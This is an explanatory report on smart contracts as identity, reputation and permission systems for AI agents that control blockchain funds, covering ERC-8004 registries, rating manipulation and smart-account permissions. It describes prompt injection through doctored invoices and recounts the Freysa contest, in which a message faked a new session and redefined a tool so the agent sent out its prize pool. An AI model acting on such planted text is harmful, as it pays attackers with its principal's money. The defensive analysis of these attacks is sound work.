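# Smart contracts as identity and permission systems for AI agents, and the limits of what they enforce

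## Accounts, smart contracts and AI agents that hold keys

A blockchain is a database stored as identical copies on many computers, called nodes, which update it by the same rules. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Every node runs it identically, and only the contract can change the data it holds. This report uses Ethereum as its reference chain. Contracts on Ethereum record the balances of tokens such as USDC, a digital currency backed by dollars. Developers now connect blockchains to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that choose and carry out actions through tools. One of these tools can be a blockchain account with money in it.

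Smart contracts help control such agents by recording which account belongs to which agent, and by refusing transactions that break rules set by the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The literature is young, but *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) found 317 relevant works in a search that ended in December 2025.

A firm might give its purchasing agent a 30-day permission to pay three approved suppliers in USDC, up to 200 USDC per payment and 1,000 USDC per calendar day. Suppose the agent owes one of them 150 USDC.

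### One payment, from signature to finality

Ethereum has two kinds of account, which its documentation describes in *Ethereum accounts*. Whoever has the private key, a long secret number, controls an ordinary account. The public key is calculated from the private key, but nobody can work back from the public key to the private one. The account's address is a shortened hash of the public key. A contract account also has an address and can hold tokens, but it has no private key. Its code determines what it does and runs only when a transaction triggers it. Ethereum now also lets an ordinary account use a contract's code, so the distinction is no longer strict. We assume for now that the firm has done the simplest thing and given its agent an ordinary account.

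The USDC contract stores a table of addresses and amounts, and the agent's USDC is an entry in that table. To pay the supplier, the agent's software writes a transaction addressed to the USDC contract and puts the supplier's address in the transaction's data field. In a worked example in *Transactions*, from the same documentation, the first four bytes of that field select the contract's transfer function, the next 32 hold the recipient's address, and the last 32 hold the amount. USDC is counted in millionths, so 150 USDC is entered as 150,000,000. Because every USDC payment goes to the same contract, a rule that checks only the address to which a transaction is sent cannot distinguish a payment to an approved supplier from a payment to anyone else.

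The software then signs the transaction with the private key. Any node can calculate the public key from the signature and so identify the account. The nodes also check a counter, the nonce, which numbers the account's transactions. Only one transaction with a given nonce can execute, so a supplier who copied the signed payment could not broadcast it again and collect another 150 USDC.

A valid transaction waits in a pool until a validator, a node whose turn it is to propose a block, includes it. The contract code then runs, and if the agent's balance is at least 150 USDC, it lowers one entry in the table and raises the other. If the balance is too small, the transaction reverts, meaning that the nodes undo all its effects on chain data. Programmers call this atomic execution. A transaction that pays a supplier and then records the invoice number in a second contract will do both or neither,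 unless the programmer wrote the first contract to tolerate a failure in the second.

The sender pays a fee even when a transaction reverts. Each computation on Ethereum uses gas, which the sender pays for in ether, the network's currency. *Gas and fees*, another page of the documentation, gives the formula as gas used × (base fee + tip), where the protocol sets the base fee and the sender offers the tip to the validator. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units of gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), it costs 0.000252 ether. A token payment costs more because contract code has to run. The sender also sets a gas limit, which keeps a faulty program from running forever. If the program reaches the limit, the nodes undo its changes and the sender still pays for all the gas. If a test in the contract fails, the sender pays only for the gas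 used up to that point. An agent that keeps resending a payment that reverts can therefore use up its ether without transferring any USDC.

A transaction becomes final only after validators confirm the block that contains it. The block is first "justified" and then "finalized", and after that only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could alter it. No bank can reverse the payment, so if the agent paid the wrong supplier, the firm has to ask the supplier to return the money.

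### What contract code can read

All of this works only if every node that runs the same code on the same data gets the same answer. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describe the chain as a deterministic state machine. Let *s* be the current state of all accounts and *t* a transaction. The chain is then a function δ with

δ(*s*, *t*) = *s*′

where *s*′ is the next state, and the function has no value if *t* is invalid in *s*. Nothing else goes in. If contract code could look up a price on a website, one node might get 3 and another, half a second later, 7, and their copies of the database would part ways. So a contract can read only chain data (its own records, those of other contracts, the time stamped on the block) and whatever the transaction supplies.

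A contract that tracks spending can verify that the purchasing agent has spent 850 USDC since midnight. It has no access to the warehouse, so it cannot verify that the goods arrived, and it cannot read the text that led the agent to pay. Someone can include a statement about these things in a transaction, as services called oracles do, but the contract can check only the statement itself, not whether it is true.

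The same requirement keeps the language model off the chain, because a model's output can differ from one run to the next on identical input. In practice the model runs on an ordinary server, and the nodes receive a signed transaction. Xia and colleagues see a trade-off in the history of on-chain automation, in which each generation of tools could do more but was harder to verify. The tools range from fixed scripts, which a programmer can prove correct, to language models, which nobody can prove correct with present methods.

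### Identity, authentication and authorisation

Everyday talk of "access" tends to merge three separate questions about a signed transaction. Identity is about which account is acting, authentication is about whether the signer holds that account's key, and authorisation is about whether the account may do this particular thing now.

A signature authenticates a transaction by proving that someone used the account's key, but it does not show who used it or whether the firm approved the payment. If the purchasing agent signs one payment of 150 USDC to an approved supplier and another to an address nobody at the firm recognizes, both signatures are valid. A thief who has copied the key can also produce a valid signature. The address itself provides little information about identity. It is a unique label that anyone can create for free, and it does not identify the model behind it or the firm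 responsible for it. Agent registries attempt to supply that information.

For authorisation, Xia and colleagues define a permission policy as a function *P*(*a*, *t*, *s*) that returns "allow" or "deny" for an agent *a*, a transaction *t* and a state *s*. The state is necessary because limits depend on what has already happened. Under the firm's rules, the policy allows five payments of 200 USDC to an approved supplier in one day. It denies a sixth with the same recipient and amount and a valid signature, but allows it the next morning.

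An ordinary account has no such function, or only a trivial one that allows anything its key signs, as long as the funds are there. Algithami therefore calls the private key a bearer asset, unlike the keys that web services issue, which the service can restrict to certain uses. Giving an agent the key to an ordinary account means treating authentication as authorisation. The firm's limits of 200 and 1,000 USDC might then exist in a staff handbook or in the agent's instructions, but no node would check them.

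### How a language model comes to propose a payment

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and carries out the calls that the model writes in an agreed format. One tool might fetch unpaid invoices and another might send USDC. Algithami divides the process from reading information to making a payment into six stages: the agent observes (reads balances, prices and documents), reasons about what it has read, plans an action, obtains authorisation, executes the action by signing and submitting the transaction, and verifies the result.

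A problem at the first stage can go unnoticed until the fifth. The model receives its principal's instructions and the documents it has fetched as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in what an agent reads to change what it does. For example, an invoice might falsely state that the supplier's payment address has changed. If the model acts on that statement, the software will build a valid transaction and sign it with the right key, and the transaction will pass the nodes' checks.

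The firm could write into the agent's prompt that it must pay only the three approved suppliers. This makes payments to anyone else much less likely, but its effect depends on everything else the model reads. If the rule is in the account's code instead, the nodes enforce it outside the model. They compare the recipient with a stored list and revert the transaction if the recipient is missing, whatever argument persuaded the agent to try. Better models can make the prompt rule more reliable, but it will still depend on the model following it. The account's rule covers only what someone wrote into it, so a needless payment of 200 USDC to an approved supplier passes.

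A public contest in November 2024 tested a rule written into an AI agent's prompt. Freysa, a language-model agent, controlled a prize pool, and anyone could pay to send it messages. It was instructed not to release the money, and its prompt included the line: "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances" (The Block, *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, 2024). The first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78% with each further message, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. The contest drew 482 messages from 195 players. Some players posed as security auditors, and one appealed to mutual trust between humanity and machines.

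The winning message targeted the meaning of the agent's tools instead of the rule. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Simon Willison published what he believed was the winning text, taken from the site's own code. It imitated the start of a new session, redefined approveTransfer as the function for incoming money, and then offered a $100 contribution. The model called approveTransfer, which sent out the whole pool. The Block valued the pool at $47,316.05, and The Decoder reported it as 13.19 ether.

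Willison distrusts such contests when the prompt is secret, but he noted that anyone could inspect this game's prompt and source code. He described it as in effect a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Its makers wanted the game to be winnable, so its results don't show how often working agents fail. Models have also changed a great deal since, and the winning message may well fail today. In the game, 481 messages failed, but one was enough to win the pool because the payout required only the model's decision. If the pool had been in a contract that could pay only three listed addresses, the same message might still have led the model to make the same call, but the transfer to the winner would have reverted.

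### Where a contract stands between agent and assets

Some systems that combine an agent with a blockchain have no such contract. Algithami sorts the systems in the survey into five patterns by the agent's authority.

| Pattern | The purchasing agent's part | What stands between the agent and the money |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analytics | Reports which invoices are due | The agent has no power to pay |
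| Simulation and intent generation | Drafts a payment and previews its effects | A person who signs or declines |
| Delegated execution | Pays within set limits | A contract that checks each transaction |
| Autonomous signing | Signs payments with nobody approving each one | A signing service with its own rules, off the chain |
| Multi-agent workflows | Proposes payments that other agents vote on | A contract that counts the votes |

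Only delegated execution and multi-agent workflows are designed to constrain the agent with a contract. A read-only agent does not need one, though it can still do harm by misinforming the person who pays. An agent that drafts payments relies on that person to check them, but few people can read a transaction's data field, which is a string of hexadecimal digits. Ethereum's documentation calls approving a transaction without being able to read it "blind signing". A newer standard lets wallets translate the digits into a plain sentence before the user signs.

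The firm's limits call for delegated execution. The USDC sits in a smart account, a blockchain account controlled by contract code, and the agent gets a secondary key that the code accepts only within those limits. Algithami argues that this pattern bounds the loss, because the account rejects any payment over $200 even if an attacker takes over the agent completely. The risk then lies in how the rules are written. If they name the contracts that the agent may call but not the functions, for instance, the agent can call any function on those contracts, including ones nobody meant to allow.

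Autonomous signing may look similar from the firm's side, since it also uses spending caps and lists of approved addresses, but here the signing service applies them. The key sits in protected hardware, or several parties each hold a share of it and sign jointly, and the service checks each payment before it releases a signature. The chain receives an ordinary transaction with one ordinary signature, so if an insider or an intruder gets a payment past the service, nodes have no basis for rejecting it. A firm can add a smart account behind the signing service to have both checks, but autonomous signing does not require one.

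In a multi-agent workflow, one agent proposes a payment, others examine it, and another carries it out once a contract has recorded enough approvals. Algithami ranks the five patterns by rising authority and risk, but this last pattern fits the ranking badly because its purpose is to remove the danger of trusting a single agent. How much of that danger it removes depends on whether the voting agents are independent. The contract counts three approvals from copies of one model the same as three from independent agents, even if all the copies have read the same doctored invoice.

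## How agents are registered and rated on a blockchain

Suppose the firm needs a fourth supplier, and its purchasing agent finds a sales agent online that offers the right goods and gives a blockchain address for payment. Before ordering, the purchasing agent needs to check which company runs the sales agent and whether earlier customers got what they paid for. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard titled "Trustless Agents", is meant to put this information on a blockchain, where any program can read it.

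*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three contracts for each chain: an Identity Registry that lists agents, a Reputation Registry that collects ratings of them, and a Validation Registry that records independent checks of their work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, although Quicknode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, still listed the standard as a draft in May. Registration does not allow an agent to spend anyone's money, so the firm still needs another contract to enforce its limits of 200 and 1,000 USDC.

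### Registering an agent

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the contracts now in use. To register an agent, its supplier calls a function of the Identity Registry, which creates a token and gives it the next free number. The token follows ERC-721, the standard for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), each of which is unique and has one owner. The token's number is also the agent's number on that chain. A supplier that registers the same agent on two chains gets two tokens with unrelated numbers.

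The token contains almost no information about the agent beyond a pointer to a registration file. The file gives the agent's name, a description and a list of services, which are the addresses where other programs can reach it. Many of these services use MCP, a protocol that connects language models to tools, or A2A, a protocol for exchanging messages and tasks between agents. The file can also list registrations on other chains, but the registry does not verify them. The supplier can leave the pointer empty at first and fill it in later.

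If the file is on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can change it without a transaction. On IPFS, a file-sharing network, a file's address depends on a hash of its contents, a short code that changes whenever the contents change. An edited file therefore has a new address, which the owner has to record on the chain. Some owners avoid outside storage by writing the whole file into the pointer, as they did for 81% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain.

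The registry also has a field for the agent's payment wallet, which at first contains the owner's address. To change the address, the owner must submit a signature from the new wallet, so a supplier cannot list a stranger's account as its own. Quicknode warns developers not to confuse the two addresses. The owner's account administers the registration, while the agent signs and acts with the wallet. A supplier can therefore keep the owner's key offline and give the agent only the wallet's key.

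The owner can transfer the token, like any NFT. The new owner gets the agent's number and the power to change its file, and the registry clears the old payment wallet. The ratings stay, because the Reputation Registry stores them under the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good record that someone else earned. ERC-8217, a related proposal on Ethereum's standards site, would tie a registration to another NFT so that both always have the same owner.

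### Ratings and validation requests

After a purchase, the firm's agent can rate the sales agent. It submits the sales agent's number, a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags that describe what the value measures. A value of 995 with one decimal place and the tag "uptime" would mean 99.5% uptime. The rating can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment.

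The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from its operators, the accounts that the owner has authorised to manage the registration. It accepts ratings from everyone else without checking whether the reviewer has used the agent. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but it stays on the record, marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, so the supplier could answer a complaint with evidence of a refund.

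A rating can contain very little information about an agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) records a rating from the day after the launch that gave agent 14645 a value of 80, with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The rating mentions no task or payment, and the comment could apply to any agent in the registry.

The Validation Registry is for work where customers' opinions are not enough. In a later draft on Ethereum's standards site, the agent's owner or operator submits a request with the validator's address and a pointer to the job's inputs and outputs. Only that validator can respond, with a number from 0 to 100, and it can respond again later to replace a provisional result. The validator might repeat the work with its own deposit at stake, or check a mathematical proof or a statement from secure hardware. Because the agent's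 owner or operator chooses the validator, a score of 100 means little unless the reader knows who gave it.

So far the Validation Registry exists mainly as a specification. Xiong and colleagues found none deployed on a main network up to 13 May 2026. In June, 0G Labs (2026) added only its chain's identity and reputation contracts to the standard's official list. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* page lists the same two types of contract, and according to the documentation of *erc8004 0.4.1*, a programming library, the official list has no address for the Validation Registry.

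### What changed between the drafts and the deployed contracts

The standard changed a great deal in the months before its launch, especially in its rules on who can rate an agent.

| | Draft of August 2025 | Later draft | Deployed contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number, a web domain and an account address | A token that points to a file | A token that points to a file, and a payment wallet that must sign |
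| Who can rate | Registered clients that the agent has authorised | Any client with the agent's signed permission | Anyone except the owner and operators |
| Rating | An optional whole number in a file that the client publishes | 0 to 100, on the chain | Almost any number, positive or negative, on the chain |
| Validation | A response from 0 to 100 before the request expires | A response from 0 to 100, with later updates | No contract on a main network by 13 May 2026 |

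In the August draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. In Ethereum's later draft, the agent signed a permission with an expiry date and a maximum number of ratings, and the contract rejected any rating without that permission. The deployed function, which Quicknode shows in a code sample, has no field for such a permission, so a client can now rate an agent without its authorisation.

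If reviewers need a supplier's permission, a dishonest supplier can withhold it from real customers and give it to its own accounts. The later draft acknowledged that its permissions did not prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many identities that appear independent. The deployed rule lets a cheated customer complain without the supplier's consent, but it also lets competitors who never bought anything do so.

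### From the token to the running model

To learn something about the sales agent from its registration, the purchasing agent has to follow a chain of links:

token → owner's key → registration file → service address → running model

Cryptography secures the link between the token and the owner's key. All nodes agree on which account owns the token, and only that account or its operators can change the pointer. The link to the file is just as strong if the file is on IPFS or inside the pointer. If the file is on a web server, the chain shows only that the owner chose that web address. According to the later draft, the standard "cryptographically ensures" that the file belongs to the agent, but this is too strong for files on web servers.

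The file doesn't prove that an agent is linked to the service it lists, because anyone can register a token and list a well-known supplier's web address. De Rossi and colleagues left it to users to check domains, because a contract could not do so without an oracle. The first draft also tied each agent to one domain, so someone could watch for pending registrations and claim a valuable domain first. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one developer proposed letting owners reserve a domain in coded form and reveal it later. Another replied that a stranger could still cheaply register popular domains before their owners did, and wanted the registry to let several agents claim the same domain. The later draft avoided the problem by identifying agents by token number.

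A supplier can support its claim by publishing a small file with the agent's number at a fixed location on its own website, so that the registration and the website point to each other. The wallet company Cobo recommends this step to its users, but RNWY, a service that scores agents, notes that the standard neither requires nor enforces it. Xiong and colleagues found that the check of this location succeeded for 1.9% of registrations on the Base chain, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. ERC-8126, another proposal on Ethereum's site, would have outside verifiers fetch the registration file and check its claims.

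Nothing in the registry connects the service address to a particular model. A developer raised this in the discussion thread, since agents can behave very differently with different models. The reply was that customers who need a certain model can ask for validation that covers it, and others can rely on reputation. Without a Validation Registry on a main network, reputation is all the standard offers. The supplier could replace an expensive model with a cheap one while keeping the same token, key, file and address, along with the ratings earned with the old model.

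A registration also outlasts the service it describes. If the supplier goes out of business and its server shuts down, the token remains in the registry. RNWY warns that someone could then register a new agent with the same name and description, and that nobody could tell the copy from the original. This is exaggerated because the copy would have a different number and a later registration date, but a purchasing agent that searched by name could easily miss the difference.

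*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says an agent's identity should connect its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Of these, ERC-8004 secures only the wallet address, though a registration file can include claims about the others.

### Identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID), which comes from work on digital identity outside ERC-8004, is a name that its holder controls without depending on a central provider. It points to a document with the holder's public keys and service addresses. An ERC-8004 token has much the same function, and a registration file can include a DID. Some developers in the discussion thread wanted to make DIDs part of the registry itself.

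A verifiable credential is a signed statement by one party about another. For example, a chamber of commerce might sign a statement that a company controls the sales agent's DID. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an issuer signs the credential, the holder stores it and presents it when needed, and a verifier looks up the issuer's public key in a registry to check the signature. The registry also lists credentials that issuers have withdrawn. Some signature schemes let the holder prove one fact from a credential, such as that the company has passed an identity check, without revealing the rest.

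With a DID, the sales agent can prove that it has the same key as last month, but anyone can create a DID, so it does not show who has the key. A credential adds an issuer's statement about the agent, which is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. Unlike a public rating, a credential from the chamber of commerce cannot be outweighed by a thousand new accounts, because the purchasing agent decides which issuers to accept. An issuer could also certify which model an agent uses, but the supplier could change the model the next day.

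### Binding an identity to code

Lin and colleagues try to prevent such substitutions by making the agent's program part of its identity. In their system, Binding Agent ID (BAID), the owner hashes the program and its configuration separately, combines the two hashes with a user number and a name, and records the result in a contract. A thief who steals the agent's key can still sign messages but cannot pass as the agent, because BAID also requires a proof that the registered program is running.

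A zero-knowledge virtual machine produces this proof by running a program and creating a short piece of data showing that a program with a given hash produced a given output. Others can check the proof without running the program again or seeing its private inputs. A BAID agent first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, and then that the agent's configuration matches the hash on the chain. It then proves each step of its work. Every new proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed. The agent also presents a credential in which its owner states what it may do.

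Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Proving the face match took 15 seconds, the configuration 31 seconds and each step of work about 40 seconds. The program itself ran in less than 20 milliseconds each time, and checking a proof took at most 93 milliseconds. A firm could accept these delays for an occasional purchase order, but an agent that takes 100 steps would spend more than an hour on proofs. Registering an agent used 507,763 gas, or about 0.006 ether at a fee of 12 gwei per unit of gas.

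BAID's proof does not cover the language model, which runs on a remote server that the registered program calls over the internet. BAID can prove that a reply came from a particular company's server, but not which model generated it. The provider can therefore change the model without changing the agent's identity. The proof is also valid if the program passes a doctored invoice to the model, because the program still ran as its owner registered it.

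The face check has a similar gap. The proof shows that two sets of numbers are similar enough, but not that a camera has just recorded one of them, so a copy of the stored template might pass. Legitimate updates also cause problems, because every bug fix gives the program a new hash. The owner then has to update the record, and customers must decide whether ratings of the old version still apply.

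### What the registrations contain

Xiong and colleagues examined how people use ERC-8004. They collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch on each chain to 13 May 2026, and retrieved the files these records linked to. The data cover 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
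| Empty pointer | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Sybil-flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The 3%, 4% and 15% are the shares of agents whose file the researchers could retrieve, was in the correct format and declared a service. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers counted agents whether or not the service responded, so some of them may not work. The percentages also leave out a few agents that declare a service but have a file in the wrong format.

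An owner may leave the pointer empty to reserve a number before the project is ready. But owners who fill in the pointer later usually do so within a day, which suggests that most of the empty registrations will stay empty. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of the total. The top 1% of wallets there own 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration has a harmless explanation. An account connected to Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 tokens and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses.

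BNB Smart Chain has many more valid files, but most are copies. Two templates account for 85% of the agents there with a usable description. Across the three chains, the researchers classified only 0.9% of agents as "genuine", meaning that the registration was fairly complete and the owner had been active after setup. This probably underestimates the share of working agents, because an agent can serve customers for months without any change to its registration.

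*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara) also reports many registrations but little evidence of activity, most of it from a small group of agents. In an early sample, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) counts 980 ratings from 197 clients.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Anyone who wants a score for an agent calculates it by averaging the ratings they choose to include, because the contracts do not store an official score. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on such an average and conclude that the deployed registry meets none of them.

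Before ratings can be combined, they must measure the same thing on the same scale, a condition the researchers call commensurability. Reviewers use the value field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Averaging a quality rating of 95 with a revenue figure of 1,650 gives 872.5, a meaningless number. Using only ratings that share a tag does not always solve the problem. Ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, probably because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale.

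The next condition is robustness, which means that a few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the mean to *t* with a single rating *v*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*, so the new mean is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

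The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To reduce the mean to 0, an attacker needs

*v* = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 = −155,044.8

The contract accepts this number because its limit is 10³⁸ in either direction. Additional honest ratings would not protect the agent, because the attacker could submit a larger number.

The later draft's scale of 0 to 100 would have prevented this, because one rating of 0 would lower the agent's mean only from 99.9 to about 99.84. A small number of new ratings could still shift the mean of an agent that has few. For example, if an agent has four ratings with a mean of 60, twelve ratings of 100 raise the mean to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, among tags that seem to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each chain needs only one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

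A median rating is harder to manipulate than a mean, because an attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. But the median cost of submitting a rating was only $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, 1,552 false ratings would cost about $4.

Groundedness, another of the conditions, requires each rating to reflect a real interaction. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent USDC in the form used by x402, a protocol for small payments between programs. A reader therefore has no way to distinguish a customer's rating from one by someone who never used the agent. The ratings could still be genuine, since some agents are free and customers can pay in other ways.

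The researchers' remaining condition is economic soundness, which means that manipulating a score should cost more than an attacker can gain from it. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the price of a false rating, though an attacker would not necessarily gain the whole amount. The incentive to cheat grows with the size of the orders. If the purchasing agent chose suppliers by their scores, one 200 USDC order would be worth about 74,000 times the price of a rating on Base.

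### Coordinated reviewers

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, since someone has to send a new account the money to pay its fees. They then grouped reviewers with the same first funder. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

Accounts funded from the same source may have different owners. Exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who bought ether on the same exchange could be grouped together. The method can also miss coordinated reviewers, because it ignores contracts as funders. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no transactions afterwards.

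On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, almost three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and most of these ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, a smaller group of nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents. These rating patterns are better evidence of coordination than shared funding alone.

Removing all ratings by flagged reviewers left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with none. Among agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged ratings make up most of the public record on two of the three chains. Many may come from automated programs that rate agents in bulk without trying to promote any agent.

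### Filtering by reviewer

Readers were never meant to trust a simple average of all ratings. The later draft of the standard warns that such an average invites Sybil attacks, and others were expected to build reputation systems that also judge the reviewers. The registry's role is to publish ratings in a common format. Its summary function now requires a list of the reviewers whose ratings it should count, as the documentation of *erc8004 0.4.0* also states. If the firm counts only ratings from five companies it already knows, an attacker with a thousand new accounts cannot affect the result.

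Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected system for judging reviewers does not exist yet, and that outside scoring services have to work with the same poor data. Private efforts have begun, though. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets out one company's rules for ratings, which it applies with a list of trusted reviewers. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains how to convert star ratings to a hundred-point scale and advises catalogues to let users filter by reviewer. These efforts help only those who adopt them, and two services with different lists of trusted reviewers can give the same agent different scores.

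The proposed defence, relying on a list of known reviewers, works for a firm that already knows reviewers it can trust. But the standard's stated purpose is to help agents deal with each other without pre-existing trust, and such a list requires some. It also does little for a new supplier whose first customers are not on anyone's list.

The researchers recommend that the contracts give each tag a fixed unit and range, and that the default summary use a median or similar measure and limit each reviewer's influence. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also recommend that the registry group reviewers by funding or verified identity, and that influence over a score become more expensive as more money depends on it, for example through deposits that reviewers lose if they post false reviews.

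They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would remove most current ratings, but a supplier could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and submit a rating with genuine proof of payment, losing only the fees.

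## How permissions are written into an agent's account

The firm's limits bind its purchasing agent only if they are in the code of the smart account that holds the USDC. Ethereum developers have proposed several standards for how such an account receives a request, checks it and carries it out.

### One request through ERC-4337

A contract runs only when a transaction triggers it, so someone with an ordinary account has to send that transaction and pay the fee. ERC-4337, the dominant standard for smart accounts, specifies how this is done without changing the network's rules. Its design comes from *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021).

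The agent's software writes a user operation, a message that resembles a transaction. The message specifies the firm's smart account as the sender, the call the account should make (here, a transfer of 150 USDC to the supplier), a nonce and fee limits. The software then uses the agent's key to sign a hash of these fields, together with the chain ID and the address of a shared contract called the entry point. Nobody can then change the amount or reuse the signature on another chain.

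The software sends the operation to a bundler, a node that collects user operations and submits them together in one transaction. The bundler first simulates the account's validation code to see whether the account would accept the operation and pay for it. It then sends the bundle to the entry point, which goes through the operations twice:

1. In the validation loop, the entry point calls each account's validation code. That code decides what counts as a valid signature. It could accept a passkey, as Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, points out, or a key that the firm has given to an agent.
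2. In the execution loop, the entry point calls each account again to carry out its operation. The firm's account now calls the USDC contract, which moves the 150 USDC.

The entry point repays the bundler from the account's deposit or from a paymaster, a contract that pays other accounts' fees. If a bundler ignores an operation, the agent can send it to another bundler. The account has to reject calls from anyone except the entry point, or a stranger could skip validation and call the account directly to transfer its money.

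The firm's programmer has to choose whether each rule belongs in the validation loop or the execution loop. In the 2021 text, validation code cannot read the time or any changing data outside its own account. If it could, an operation might pass the bundler's simulation and fail moments later on the chain, leaving the bundler to pay for it. A related standard on Ethereum's site confirms that these restrictions apply only to validation. The account can therefore check the signature and the list of suppliers during validation, but a daily cap fits more naturally in execution because it depends on the date.

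Whether the account checks a permission during validation or execution affects whether it pays for a refused operation. If validation fails, the bundler drops the operation and the account pays nothing. If execution fails, the account still pays for gas, so the firm needs a separate limit on fees or a paymaster that stops paying after a while.

Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 381,489 gas for creating a simple account of this kind, about 18 times the cost of a plain transfer of ether.

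### Contract code in an ordinary account

A firm can add a contract's code to an ordinary account it already has without moving its money. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), which became part of Ethereum with the Pectra upgrade, lets the account's owner sign an authorisation that names a contract. A new type of transaction then writes a pointer to that contract into the account. Calls to the account now run the contract's code, while the address and the tokens stay where they are. The pointer remains after the transaction ends. The specification calls it a "delegation indicator", although the pointer gives no other account permission to do anything.

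The new code does not restrict the account's original private key, which keeps its full power. A later proposal on Ethereum's standards site would let an account permanently disable that key. Until that is possible, the firm has to keep the original key away from the agent and give the agent a different one. Xia and colleagues also cite a security analysis which found that combining EIP-7702 with ERC-4337 allows attacks that are not possible with either alone.

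### Session keys and delegations

The agent can have a separate key called a session key, which the smart account accepts only within stated limits and until a stated time. The account stores the key's address with those limits. When an operation arrives, the account's code identifies the key that signed it, looks up that key's limits and checks the request against them.

A delegation does much the same with a signed message. The firm's account signs a statement that the agent's address may act for it under certain conditions, and the firm sends it to the agent. Signing takes no transaction, so the chain has no record of the grant until the agent uses it. The firm therefore has to keep its own list of the delegations it has signed.

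*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common way to use delegations. The agent calls the redeemDelegations function on a contract called the delegation manager, submitting the delegation and the action it wants. If the manager finds the delegation valid, it has the firm's account carry out the action. An agent can redeem several delegations in one call, and then either all the actions take effect or none do. Whoever writes the manager decides the format of a delegation and the conditions it can contain.

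The wallet company MetaMask has built a working version. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes how its manager verifies the signature and then calls a separate contract, a "caveat enforcer", for each condition. One enforcer might check the recipient and another the amount. If all accept, the manager triggers the payment and then calls the enforcers again to check the outcome. A delegation is limited only by its conditions. According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, a delegation without any gives "infinite and unbounded authority", so if a programmer forgets to add a daily cap, there is no daily limit on what the agent can spend.

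Someone has to grant a permission before an agent can use it. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines the message an application sends to ask a wallet for one. The message states the chain, the address that will use the permission, the permission's type and size, and rules such as an expiry time. The wallet shows the request to its user, who approves or rejects it.

The wallet may grant a different amount from the one requested, because the user can raise or lower it if the application permits adjustments. In the standard's example, the application requests an allowance of 500,000,000 units and forbids adjustments, but the sample reply grants 32,768,000,000,000 units, 65,536 times as much. This is probably a mistake, but it shows why the firm should record what the wallet granted instead of what the application requested.

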